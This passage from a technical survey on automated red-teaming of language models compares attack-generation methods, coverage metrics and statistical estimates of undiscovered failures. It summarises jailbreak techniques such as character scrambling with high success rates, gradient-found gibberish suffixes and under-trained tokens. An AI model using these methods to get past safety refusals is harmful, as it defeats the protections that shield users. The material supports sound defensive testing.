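| Random | 5.3% | 30 | 0.8% | 3 |
| GCG | 7.2% | unclear | 34.7% | 0 |
| TAP | 41.8% | 255 | 25.6% | 68 |
| PAIR | 61.4% | 291 | 63.2% | 73 |
| MAP-Elites | 63.0% | 370 | 36.3% | 146 |

The paper gives 173 failing cells for GCG on Llama-3-8B, which can't be right, because 7.2% of the grid is only 45 cells.

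On Llama-3-8B, the methods that revise prompts with a language model filled about eight to twelve times as many cells as random sampling. PAIR filled almost as many as MAP-Elites, even though it has no archive. A model that revises its own attacks can evidently reach widely spread cells in this grid, which is evidence against the idea that model-written attacks are always narrow.

However, the grid suits language models well because making a request more indirect or the writer more authoritative is an ordinary editing task. Half of the mutations in the MAP-Elites search used an instruction to move the prompt along one of these two dimensions. GPT-5-Mini both wrote the mutations and placed each prompt on the grid, so it assessed its own success at following the instruction.

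GCG had little chance of filling this grid, because adding a string of tokens doesn't make a request more indirect or its writer more important. If a grid of the same size instead measured the share of characters that are not letters and how rare the prompt's tokens are in ordinary text, randomly scrambling characters would fill many of the cells, while fluent writing would leave most of them empty, so the ranking of the methods could reverse without any change in how they search.

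"Random" is also a weak baseline. It sampled prompts instead of mutating stored ones, so the two methods differ in both their use of an archive and how they make new prompts. On Llama-3-8B, Random found failures in 30 of the 33 cells it reached (91%), while MAP-Elites found them in 94% of the cells it filled. The model failed in almost every cell that either method reached, so the methods differed mainly in how many cells they reached. The experiment shows that language models can vary attacks along dimensions that someone has named, but the library's date problem lies along one that nobody has.

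### Failures found by non-fluent searches

Some important failures came to light because researchers tested inputs that no fluent writer would be likely to produce.

Randomly altering the characters in a request can get past a model's refusals. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), John Hughes and others repeatedly scrambled letters and changed capitalization in harmful requests. With up to 10,000 variations per request, they got harmful answers from GPT-4o for 89% of the requests and from Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 78%.

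Gradient search uses a model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to its input would make a chosen answer more likely. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and others used it to find strings of tokens, mostly gibberish, that made open models comply with harmful requests. Some of the strings also worked on commercial models whose internals the researchers could not see.

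Other failures involve tokens that rarely appeared in a model's training data. In 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that GPT models could not repeat certain tokens, including one made from a Reddit username, and produced unrelated words instead. A year later, Sander Land and Max Bartolo developed a way to detect such tokens from a model's weights and found them in many models.

Under-trained tokens are an extreme case of a blind spot shared by proposer and target. Training gives very low probability to tokens that almost never appear in the data, so a model rarely generates the tokens it hasn't learned to process as input. If the proposer is the same model as the target, or was trained on similar data with the same vocabulary, millions of fluent prompts might not include any of these tokens.

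All these experiments used models that are now old, and current ones may resist the particular attacks. The experiments still show that whole kinds of failure can be triggered by inputs that a model that writes fluent text rarely produces. None of them shows that a language model could not have found the same faults. Models can misspell words and encode text when told to, and the AutoPI sweep succeeded with six of the eight text-disguising techniques on its list, while each rival succeeded with three. But that sweep used no token-level search, and its scope excludes strings found by optimization.

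Large developers combine both kinds of search. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a red team that uses several automated attackers. One adds random tokens to an attack, keeps them if they raise its chance of success, and repeats. Others work in natural language. Wallace and colleagues call token-level searches complementary to their own approach, but note that these searches often need many queries and access to the target's internals, and often transfer poorly to new models.

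The boundary between the two kinds is also becoming less clear. GPT-Red can write and run code that builds its attacks, for example by filling in templates or repeating strings. A model that writes a program to scramble characters can test text that it would almost never write directly.

### When it matters that attacks look realistic

One argument for fluent attacks is that they are closer to what people really send. Few visitors to a library's website will type twenty random tokens after their question, so an engineer with limited time should probably fix the date problem before a fault that only gibberish triggers.

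This is a good argument when red-teaming is meant to find faults that ordinary users will meet, or to decide which faults to repair first. A failure that occurs in one conversation in a thousand usually deserves more attention than one that appears only after someone tries 10,000 scrambled versions of a request. The argument also applies to safety training that should leave the model helpful, because examples of ordinary requests teach the model about the situations it will be in most often.

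Even for these purposes, fluent text is an imperfect substitute for what users write. People leave out words, mix languages, make typing mistakes and paste in error messages. "Are you open on 3/4?" is an ordinary question, but the library's proposer wrote it only once in 50,000 tries. Where privacy rules allow it, a sample of real questions would be a better guide to what users send than model-written questions.

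The argument fails when someone is trying to break the system. An attacker can use any input that works, including a string copied from someone else. Damianakis and Psounis report that people attacking a live defense disguised their text and faked its structure far more often than attacks in curated datasets do. The benchmarks researchers usually use to test agent defenses include only two to four of the six attack classes Damianakis and Psounis list.

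It is also weak for agents that read machine-generated text. Web pages, program logs and data files contain long codes and broken formatting that would look strange in a conversation, so an agent may encounter unusual tokens there even when nobody intends to attack it.

A filter that rejects improbable text can block some gibberish, which makes certain non-fluent attacks less urgent, but it does much less against fluent ones. When Munshi and colleagues added such a filter to Llama-3-8B, the search still filled 52.6% of the grid, down from 63.0% without it, and found failures in 94% of the filled cells. A strict filter can also block legitimate users who write in a rare language or paste in code.

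### The missing comparison

None of these red-teaming studies changed only the mutation operator and compared the failure modes each search found. The two AutoPI searches come closest, but both use a language model for every rewrite. Their comparison also counts techniques, which may not correspond one-to-one with failure modes.

A direct test would vary only the mutation operator and keep the seeds, archive, judge, target and budget the same. One version of the search would rewrite prompts with a language model, another would edit characters at random, and a third would change individual tokens. The researchers would then group the failures by cause, perhaps by repairing one and checking which others disappear. They would also have to choose the archive carefully, because a grid like Rainbow Teaming's might put every scrambled version of a question in the same cell and keep only one. The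 random operators would then appear to have found very little.

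## What a coverage figure shows and what it leaves out

Red-teaming studies often sum up a search with a single coverage figure, such as 63% of a grid. This could mean that the search tested something in 63% of the cells, that it found failures in 63%, or that developers have fixed the failures in 63%. Even in the last case, the figure puts no limit on how bad the worst remaining failure could be.

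### Visited, failing and repaired cells

*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) defines a separate figure for each meaning of coverage. Shihab and Afrin attacked models that score every step of a written solution to a math problem. An edit counted as a failure if it made a correct solution wrong but raised its score. MAP-Elites sorted the edits into a 5 × 5 grid by type and size.

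- *Visited coverage* is the share of cells where the search tested at least one candidate.
- *Failure coverage* is the share of cells where it found a failure.
- *Repaired coverage* is the share of cells where, after a repair, somebody has established an upper limit on the severity of any remaining failure.

The first two figures can differ greatly. When Munshi and colleagues attacked GPT-5-Mini, their search visited 72% of the grid and found no failures, whereas nearly every cell it visited for Llama-3-8B contained a failure. The GPT-5-Mini result is what a developer hopes for, but that model also wrote the attacks, so the search may have missed failures because of the model's own blind spots.

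A failure coverage of zero can also come from broken software. Shihab and Afrin's program could not read the scores of one model and returned zero throughout, which looked just like perfect robustness. They discarded the result.

Repaired coverage is the hardest to establish. Training a model on one failure from a cell may leave other failures in that cell, so Shihab and Afrin attacked again from new starting points after each repair. In their most careful comparison, attacks succeeded on 8 of 54 problems before the repair and on 2 to 4 afterwards. The largest score increase fell by a smaller proportion, from 0.33 to between 0.18 and 0.21. A second search that finds nothing may have missed the same failures as the first.

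### What a covered fraction can guarantee

Let the severity of a cell be the worst failure that any input in it can cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let ρ be the repaired fraction of the grid, ε the highest severity left in the repaired cells, and U the highest severity in the others, including any new harm from the repair itself. Shihab and Afrin prove that

average severity ≤ ρε + (1 − ρ)U

share of cells with severity above ε ≤ 1 − ρ

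worst severity ≤ the larger of ε and U

The repaired fraction limits the average severity and the share of bad cells, but not the worst severity. Suppose all 100 cells of a grid have a severity of 1, and developers repair 99 of them perfectly. The average falls to 0.01, but the worst severity is still 1. The worst severity can stay unchanged at any repaired fraction below 100%.

Shihab and Afrin illustrated this with a simulated 24 × 24 grid of 576 cells whose severities they knew. MAP-Elites explored the grid, and a simulated repair then lowered the severity of every cell the search had reached to about 0.017. The last column shows what the worst severity would be if it shrank in proportion to the unrepaired fraction.

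| Tests | Cells repaired | Worst severity left | Proportional guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

At 96% coverage, the formulas limit the average severity to about 0.04 and the share of bad cells to 4%. But the worst of the remaining cells still had a severity of 0.62, about eleven times the guess. Between 55% and 82% coverage, the worst severity did not change.

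The average also weights all cells equally. If developers have repaired 15 of the library's 16 cells, but a third of visitors' questions fall into the last one, the repairs cover 94% of the cells but only two-thirds of the questions. Shihab and Afrin give a version of the formula that weights each cell by how often people use it.

Limiting the worst case takes more information. Testers need a way to measure the distance between any two inputs. They also need a smoothness constant L, the most that severity can change per unit of distance, and a covering radius r, the greatest distance from any possible input to the nearest one they have checked. If no checked input has a severity above ε, then

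worst severity ≤ ε + L × r

With ε = 0.05, L = 2 and r = 0.1, the worst possible severity is 0.25.

This formula is hard to use for language because tiny changes to a question can change its score a lot. In the library's grid, "Are you open on 3 April?" scored 0.1 and "Are you open on 3/4?" scored 0.9. If a distance measure puts these questions 0.05 apart, L is at least 0.8/0.05 = 16. To keep the limit at 0.25, r can then be at most 0.2/16 = 0.0125. Every possible question would have to be within a quarter of the distance between these two from a checked question, and nobody can test questions that densely.

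Shihab and Afrin put rough values from their real grid into the formula, but did not claim that the result was a proven limit. The result stayed at 0.48 whether they counted 5, 10, 15 or 20 of the 25 cells as checked, because at least one whole type of edit was still missing. It fell to 0.02 only when they counted all 25.

### What a grid leaves out

Coverage treats all the inputs in a cell as interchangeable. "Are you open on 13/4?" and "Are you open on 3/4?" both belong in the library's cell for questions about opening hours with dates written only in digits. The assistant will probably get the first one right, because there is no thirteenth month, but the second could mean 3 April or 4 March. If the search tests only the first question and the assistant answers it correctly, the cell counts as visited with no failure found.

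Some failures depend on features that the grid doesn't measure. The branch mix-up landed in the cell for opening hours and weekdays only because the question mentioned Saturday. MAP-Elites keeps one candidate per cell, so the archive would not record another fault in that cell if it scored slightly lower.

A single fault can also fill many cells. In Shihab and Afrin's largest run, ten cells contained failures, mostly because of one weakness. They scored each solution by averaging its step scores, so adding harmless, high-scoring steps raised the solution's score. Failure coverage also depended on the search method. With the same number of tests, it ranged from 12% for a search that pursued only the largest score increase to 48% for one that tried every cell in turn.

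High coverage is easy to reach when the categories are broad. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) report full category coverage in an attack on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They used six categories, such as data leaks and tool misuse, and counted a category as covered once one prompt in it succeeded. Six successful prompts, one in each category, could therefore have produced the same coverage figure as the 47 failures they found. Munshi and colleagues attacked the same model using a grid of 625 cells and found failures in 23% of them.

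### Estimating the chance of something new

Testers can also estimate what they have missed from the failures they have found, without using a grid. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next animal in a survey will belong to a new species. The *Good-Turing estimate* is

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ f₁/n

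where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

Suppose a search has found 2,000 failures in the library's assistant, and they fall into 60 failure modes, 40 of which occurred only once. The chance that the next failure belongs to a new mode is about 40/2,000, or 2%. If we remove one of the 2,000 failures at random, there is a 2% chance that it is one of those 40, and only then does none of the other 1,999 share its mode. The next failure is in almost the same position relative to the 2,000 before it.

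The 2% is a rate per failure, not per question. If it took 10,000 questions to produce the 2,000 failures, the chance that the next question exposes a new mode is about 40/10,000, or 0.4%.

Nor does the estimate show how many modes remain. The missing 2% could consist of 40 modes with a chance of 0.05% each, or 4,000 with a chance of 0.0005% each. A related formula from ecology, Chao1, gives a rough minimum for the total:

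total kinds ≈ kinds found + f₁²/(2f₂)

Here f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If the search has seen 16 modes exactly twice, the total is at least about 60 + 1,600/32 = 110.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied these methods to *fuzzing*, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. He ran a fuzzer called AFL for a week on a library that reads JPEG images. The "species" were the different paths inputs can take through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had seen 447 paths exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, it had seen 95 paths exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

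AFL had not found a crash, but the estimate is still useful. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that it gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes an error. The limit holds because any such input would count as a new species.

The estimated total was less stable. At 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, and the Chao1 estimate of the total was about 6,400. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimate had fallen to 5,408.

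Good-Turing estimates can also be off by chance. According to a guarantee that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites, the error is at most

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)

with probability at least 1 − γ, where N is the number of observations. For 2,000 failures and 95% confidence, this is about 11 percentage points, so the guarantee only limits the chance of a new mode to about 13%. The formula has to hold for every possible distribution, and the error is usually much smaller. But a developer who needs a firm guarantee can't treat 2% as the upper limit.

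The estimate can also mislead testers who check it repeatedly and stop as soon as it looks low enough, because they may stop when it happens to be below the true value. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper limit that remains valid no matter when testing stops.

The method works like a betting game. In a simplified version, a gambler starts with $1 and bets that the chance of a new failure mode is below 1%. Each test without a new mode multiplies the money by 1.01, and each new mode multiplies it by 0.01. If the true chance is 1% or more, the gambler can't expect to gain and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. So if the gambler reaches $20, which takes about 300 tests in a row without a new mode, testers can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1%.

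The actual method combines many such bets so that early discoveries don't permanently ruin the gambler. On records of people working with coding agents, it gave tighter limits than a standard Good-Turing bound. It also lets developers define a new failure as one that their existing fixes would not prevent, which is close to what a repair team needs to know.

### The estimate depends on who is asking

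In the basic version, Li and colleagues assume that testers draw their tasks independently from the same distribution as real use. A language model that writes the tests draws from a different distribution. If the library's proposer writes a date with a slash once in 50,000 questions, the date problem adds only 0.002 percentage points to the chance that its next question exposes a new fault. But if one visitor question in 20 contains such a date, at least 5% of real questions will hit this undiscovered fault, over ten times the 0.4% estimated from the proposer's questions.

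Böhme likewise argues that any statistical claim from fuzzing applies only to the inputs that the particular fuzzer can generate. Many programs reject a file unless it begins with the right identifying code, so a fuzzer that never produces the code may appear to have finished while most of the program remains untested. Böhme compares this to a survey of the world's rainforests that leaves out Madagascar, which has many species found nowhere else. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines full coverage for a fuzzer as everything it can reach, so a fuzzer can achieve full coverage and still miss any bugs elsewhere in the program.

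Li and colleagues extend their method to testers who draw tasks from a distribution that differs from real use, provided the testers know how it differs. The staff of a library that has never collected its visitors' questions don't have this information.

### When the search keeps changing

Good-Turing estimates also assume that the chance of seeing each kind stays the same throughout. An evolutionary search breaks this assumption because it chooses new parents based on earlier results. In Böhme's experiment, the number of paths found seemed to be leveling off at about 3,000 after almost six hours. Then AFL suddenly found many more, because it saves any input that reaches a new path and mutates it further.

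This can make a search look much closer to finished than it is. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that standard estimators substantially underestimate the remaining risk when a fuzzer learns from its results. An engineer who relied on them might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated level of safety.

Evolutionary red-teaming can also distort the count more simply. Suppose the search generates one close variant of each of the 40 failures whose modes have been seen only once, and each variant fails for the same reason as its original. No mode now has a count of one, so the estimate drops from 2% to zero, even though the variants provide no evidence about the modes not yet found.

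To avoid this, testers could freeze the search so that the archive no longer updates, generate a new batch of questions from it, and count how many expose a mode that the search had not recorded. If none of 2,000 independent questions does, they can be 95% confident that the chance of a question exposing an unrecorded mode is below about 3/2,000, or 0.15%. This figure applies only to the frozen search and its proposer.

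In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test another proposal, to wait until the number of kinds seen once equals the number seen twice. By then, feedback may no longer affect the search much. They will compare fuzzers with and without feedback, and use artificial programs whose reachable code they know completely. The library's search, with 40 modes seen once and 16 seen twice, would have to continue under this proposal.

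Estimates can also be too high, even if the search never adapts. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes a program in which the 100th test enters a long, unexplored section of code. The number of code elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by the 100 tests gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the *tests* that contain at least one element seen only once. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. On real programs, this correction reduced the median error to a fifth of what it had been. The same method suits red-teaming if one prompt can expose several faults.

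All these figures also depend on sorting failures correctly. Böhme cites a study in which even experts were right only 60% of the time about whether two pictures showed the same bumblebee species. A judge model that splits one fault into several modes creates false modes seen only once, while merging different faults hides real ones.

### Comparing two searches

A second search can reveal what the first one missed. If one search finds n₁ failure modes, another finds n₂, and m appear in both lists, the estimated total is

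N = n₁ × n₂/m

*Context Engineering* (2026) uses this formula to estimate how many defects remain after two independent reviews. Ecologists use the same idea when they tag some fish, release them, and count how many fish in the next catch have tags.

Suppose the first search of the library's assistant finds 60 modes and the second finds 50, with 30 in common. The first search found 30 of the second's 50 modes, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all modes, there are 100 in total. Together the searches found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 modes, so about 20 remain unfound.

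This reasoning requires the searches to be independent, so that finding a mode in one doesn't make it more likely to turn up in the other. Two language models may miss the same modes, since different models often give similar answers. If the assistant has another 100 modes that neither proposer triggers, the lists and the estimate stay the same, although the true total is 200.

The estimate is too low even if the shared blind spots are only partial. Suppose there are 100 easy modes, which each search finds 90% of the time, and 100 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. On average, each search finds 90 + 10 = 100 modes, and the two have 81 + 1 = 82 in common. The formula gives 100 × 100/82, or about 122 modes in total. Together the searches have found 118 different modes, so the estimate implies that about four remain, but 82 actually do.

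Searches with very different strengths cause the opposite error. If one search finds 60 modes through fluent questions, another finds 50 by scrambling characters, and only 5 appear in both lists, the formula gives 600. With no overlap, it gives no estimate, even though the number of modes is finite. *Context Engineering* describes an extreme case in which the tool that produced a piece of work found almost none of its own false citations and arithmetic errors, while a separate auditing tool found nearly all of them.

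In the original example, the second search found 20 modes that the first did not, so the first missed at least 20, whether or not the searches were independent. A large overlap is more reassuring if the two searches work in very different ways, because they are then less likely to have missed the same modes.

### Forecasting rare behavior

A company may test a model on a few thousand queries and then release it to people who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to forecast whether a behavior, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas, will appear in a much larger set of queries even if it didn't appear in testing.

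They begin with each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the behavior. A query that gets a refusal in one test might get the instructions once in 10,000 tries. The method then works as follows:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in the test set.
2. Convert each one to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of how rare such a score is.
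4. Extend the line to predict the highest probability in a larger set.

In an invented example, the line might give these values:

| Number of queries | Highest expected elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries halves the number of zeros, from eight to four to two to one. The tests with 1,000 queries would probably show nothing alarming, but the forecast for 100,000 includes a query that gets the instructions one time in ten.

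Small risks also add up when no single query is dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing the behavior, the chance that at least one does is about 86%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler statistical model were too low 72% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller experiment with complete answers, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

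The forecast assumes that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt. Both assumptions held in these experiments because one model wrote both sets of queries from the same instructions. A forecast based on the library proposer's questions would therefore predict what many more questions from that proposer would reveal, not what visitors' questions would reveal. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past use or small trials with real users, which would help with ordinary visitors but less with attackers who change their methods.

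The method also can't reveal unknown kinds of failure, since someone must define a failure before it can forecast how often that failure will occur. Because the method uses only the ten highest scores, it can miss a separate group of much riskier queries that are too rare to appear in the test set.

### What a red-teaming report should include

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low. Results can depend on who does the testing, what instructions they have, how many rounds they run and which tools are available. Readers can judge a search much better if its report includes the following figures, shown here for the library.

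| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Mutation operator | The model and version, full prompt, sampling settings, seeds and share of refusals |
| Budget | 10,000 questions, producing 2,000 failures |
| Descriptors | Topic and date format, with 14 of 16 cells visited, 9 with failures and 4 repaired |
| Overlap with a different kind of search | 60 modes from the model and 50 from random character edits, with 30 in common |
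| Modes seen only once | 40 of 60, with a note on whether the search was still adapting |

A reader comparing two reports also needs to know how each one counted success. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates are invalid because the rates measure different things. They say this is like judging two medical treatments by the two-year survival rate for one and the three-year rate for the other.

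They recommend specifying which harmful goals the attacks represent, what counts as success, the conditions of the attack, and how testers combine attempts into one rate. The way attempts are combined can change the result greatly. An attack that works on 2% of independent attempts has a success rate of 2% if testers try it once per goal, and 64% if they try it 50 times per goal and count any success.

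## Ways to widen what the proposer tries

The search would need about 150,000 questions from its proposer to have a 95% chance of finding the library's date problem. Changing the proposal distribution usually takes less compute than running the same search that long. A designer can mix in a second operator, use several models, change the prompt, reject repeats, choose other starting points or retrain the model. The evidence for these methods is uneven, partly because most studies measured the best score a search reached rather than how many kinds of candidate it found.

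### Mixing in random mutations

Suppose a search uses a random operator for a share ε of its proposals and the language model for the rest. For any parent, the proposal distribution becomes

q_mixed(child) = (1 − ε) × q_model(child) + ε × q_random(child)

Using the random operator for a fraction ε of proposals gives every child it can produce a probability above zero, including children that refusals or sampling cut-offs had excluded. With ε at 10%, anything that only the model can find takes slightly more proposals, about 1.11 times as many (1/0.9).

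A probability above zero isn't much use by itself, though. If the random operator makes 10% of the proposals and chooses evenly among a million candidates, each candidate has a 1 in 10 million chance per proposal. The model already writes a date with a slash once in 50,000 tries, which is 200 times as often. A million candidates is also a tiny space, since there are about 10³⁹ strings of 20 printable characters.

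Random operators become useful when they make small changes to stored candidates. In a 20-character question, replacing one random character with one of 95 printable characters produces any particular single-character change once in 1,900 tries on average. This covers a question's closest neighbors well, but turning "3 April" into "3/4" takes six character edits, which one mutation will practically never make.

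A random operator with some built-in knowledge of structure can make this jump. Suppose a short program finds a date, name or number in a question and rewrites it in one of 20 formats, chosen at random. If one stored question in ten contains a date and one of the formats uses slashes, the program writes a question with a slashed date once in 200 tries. If the program makes 10% of the proposals, one proposal in 2,000 is such a question, which is 25 times the model's rate. Somebody still has to list the formats, but that is much easier than guessing which one the assistant misreads.

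### Fuzzers that use both

Fuzzers have taken this combination furthest, because random mutation takes them almost no time. In *FuzzPilot*, Yao (2026) measured about 13,000 tests per second on a small program that reads JSON, a common data format. Calling a language model for a tenth of a second before every mutation would cut that to fewer than ten per second.

Several recent fuzzers therefore call the model rarely. *ATLANTIS* (2025) describes a bug-finding system that runs an ordinary fuzzer by default and has the model mutate an input only when the fuzzer has saved nothing new for two minutes. In *ELFuzz* (2025), the model writes and mutates small programs that generate the test inputs. These programs make random choices, so each one can keep generating different inputs without another call to the model.

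*Enhancing Protocol Fuzzing via LLM-Generated Semantic-Aware Mutators* (Wang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured what the combination adds when testing servers that exchange messages under fixed rules, such as mail and file-transfer servers. AFLNet, a standard fuzzer for such servers, changes the raw bytes of a message at random. In a 24-hour run, one server successfully processed only about 3% of AFLNet's mutated messages.

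The fuzzer LEMUR-Fuzz uses protocol-specific tools that GPT-5 wrote before the fuzzing began. Some of these tools change one field of a message while keeping the message valid, and others repair contradictions between fields. LEMUR-Fuzz applies both these tools and AFLNet's random edits to the same messages. Writing the tools for all ten protocols cost about $26.

LEMUR-Fuzz reached an average of 6.93% more code branches than AFLNet alone over ten 24-hour runs on each of twelve servers. The gain was 13% on one server but under 1% on two others. One of those two was OpenSSL, where a fuzzer has to complete an encrypted handshake before it can reach most of the remaining code. The combination also reached an average of 152 branches per server that neither kind of mutation reached alone. Some of these may be due to chance, because two batches of runs with the same fuzzer would also reach different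 branches.

On older server versions with known bugs, LEMUR-Fuzz found all 14 bugs that any of the tested fuzzers found, while AFLNet found 11. At least two of the three extra bugs turned up in only one or two of the ten runs, so the bug counts are weaker evidence than the coverage figures.

*SyzHarness* (2026), which covers bugs in operating-system kernels, gives a plausible reason why the two methods complement each other. A model is good at working out which operations must come first to reach a bug, but poor at guessing the exact values that trigger it. Random search can try values very quickly once those operations are in place.

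Mixing random mutations with the language model's doesn't always help. *EvoMO-SR* (2026) describes a system that evolves formulas to fit data. Its formulas became less accurate when random subtree mutations replaced the model's mutations or alternated with them. The test used only two datasets with five runs each, but we should expect this result when the goal is one accurate formula and most random changes make a good formula worse.

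Red-teaming also lacks the main advantage of fuzzing, which is that each test takes so little compute that a fuzzer can waste 97% of them. Each red-teaming test needs an answer from the target and a verdict from a judge, and both are usually calls to a large model. Random edits therefore can't make up for a low success rate with a large number of tests. They are worth trying only if they expose faults that fluent questions don't.

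### Using several models

A second model helps if it often writes candidates that the first rarely writes. The most direct evidence comes from Donaghy and Rastogi, who evolved programs for the game Core War. Their mixed search used GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model ran its own MAP-Elites search with 62 calls per round and sent its best program to the other three. Together they made 248 calls per round, almost the same as the 250 in a single-model search.

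| Search | Cells filled | QD-score |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four copies of one model, archives merged | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four different models, archives merged | 80.6% | 45.90 |

Since extra copies of one model didn't raise coverage, the gain seems to come from the differences between models. The exchanged programs also support this explanation. When the models differed, 42 to 48% of the programs a search received landed in cells it had not filled, compared with 9 to 35% when all four were copies.

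The size of the effect is uncertain. The experiment covers one game, Donaghy and Rastogi don't state how many runs they averaged, and a chart caption lists the four copies as having the highest final QD-score, which contradicts the table. They also report a single coverage figure for "one model" instead of a figure for each of the four, so the best one might have come closer to 80.6% by itself. They didn't include a search with random mutation, which might have filled the missing cells for much less money.

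Language models' outputs can become less varied as the models respond to one another. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) followed conversations between models for 1,000 rounds and scored diversity from 0.1, when ten sampled passages are all alike, to 1, when all ten differ. The average score fell from 0.716 early in the conversations to 0.696 late in them. The drop is small, and conversation isn't mutation, but the result suggests keeping some of each model's work separate.

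A search that uses several models also needs a way to set how often it calls each one. The open-source system introduced in *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) uses a *bandit*, a rule that gives more calls to the models that have produced better results so far while still occasionally trying the others. The paper describes the gain over an even split as slight in one place and significant in another.

*Formally Verified Code Synthesis for Structured Data Translation* (2026) applies such a rule to four OpenAI models. GPT-5 received 33.7% of the calls and wrote 53.5% of the successful programs, while o4-mini received 25.3% and wrote 14.1%. The rule did not account for the cost of each call. Such rules also tend to undo the benefit of a mixture, because they move calls toward the model that succeeds most often, even if its successes are all of the same kind.

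A varied archive may reduce the need for expensive models. Tanveer (2026) argues in *LEVI* that searches that fail to preserve different kinds of solution have to compensate with stronger proposers. If that's right, some of the money spent on strong models would be better spent on improving the archive.

### Instructions and sampling settings

Changing the instruction takes almost no effort, and in the neutral chains it could change the number of skeletons from six to 140. Turning on reasoning also helped, but it used more tokens per mutation. Gurkan and colleagues found that the models ranked in roughly the same order under each of four instructions, so a designer should probably choose the model first and then look for a good instruction for it.

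Some systems change the instruction during the search. When progress stalls across the whole search, *AdaEvolve* (2026) uses a separate model call to examine recent failures and suggest a different approach, such as replacing a greedy method with dynamic programming. The next mutation prompts include this suggestion. Naming an approach can greatly raise its probability, as naming a genre did for GPT-4's limericks.

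Raising the temperature is just as easy but less reliable. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules that decide which parts of a long text a language model may drop from its working memory. The researchers already knew of two families of rules, each built from different measurements of the text. They started four runs from a rule in one family to see whether any would reach the other family. They varied the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2 and the number of islands from 9 to 12, and enlarged the population.

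After 500 iterations each, none of the runs had crossed over. All four used the same model, because the planned alternative kept writing edits in a format that the software couldn't read. The experiment is therefore little evidence about changing models, but turning up the usual diversity settings clearly wasn't enough here. The picture-and-description chains that Gurkan and colleagues cite also converged, although they covered seven temperature settings.

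Another option is verbalized sampling, which means asking the model for several answers and their probabilities in one request. The model has its earlier answers in its context when it writes the later ones, so it can avoid repeating them, which it can't do in separate calls.

*TurboEvolve* uses this method as a mutation operator. The software tests every program the model returns and doesn't use the stated probabilities to choose among them. On the uncertainty inequality, where lower scores are better, the paper compared joint requests with separate calls that had the same parent and context. Each search tested about 798 programs. The joint requests reached an average score of 0.3306, compared with 0.3474 for the separate calls.

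That is a large difference for this problem, but the experiment tested no other problems and only one model, Gemini 3 Flash. The experiment also doesn't show whether asking for probabilities matters. Most of the benefit may come from asking for several different programs.

In a test on packing circles, the later answers in a set helped, but less than independent answers would have. The first of seven programs improved on its parent in 9.1% of calls, and at least one of the seven did so in 32.7%. If the seven had been independent, and each as likely as the first to improve on its parent, at least one would have done so in about 49% of calls (1 − (1 − 0.091)⁷).

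Generating several programs per call also costs less, because the model reads the parent and the instructions only once. For the same number of tested programs, *TurboEvolve* cost 71% less on average than OpenEvolve, the system it builds on, and ended with better scores in 13 of 16 comparisons. It requests more programs per call when a part of the search stalls and fewer when every call brings an improvement. On the circle problem, varying the number this way reached a good score after 212 programs, while the best fixed number needed 369, though both ended with the same score.

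### Rejecting near-duplicates

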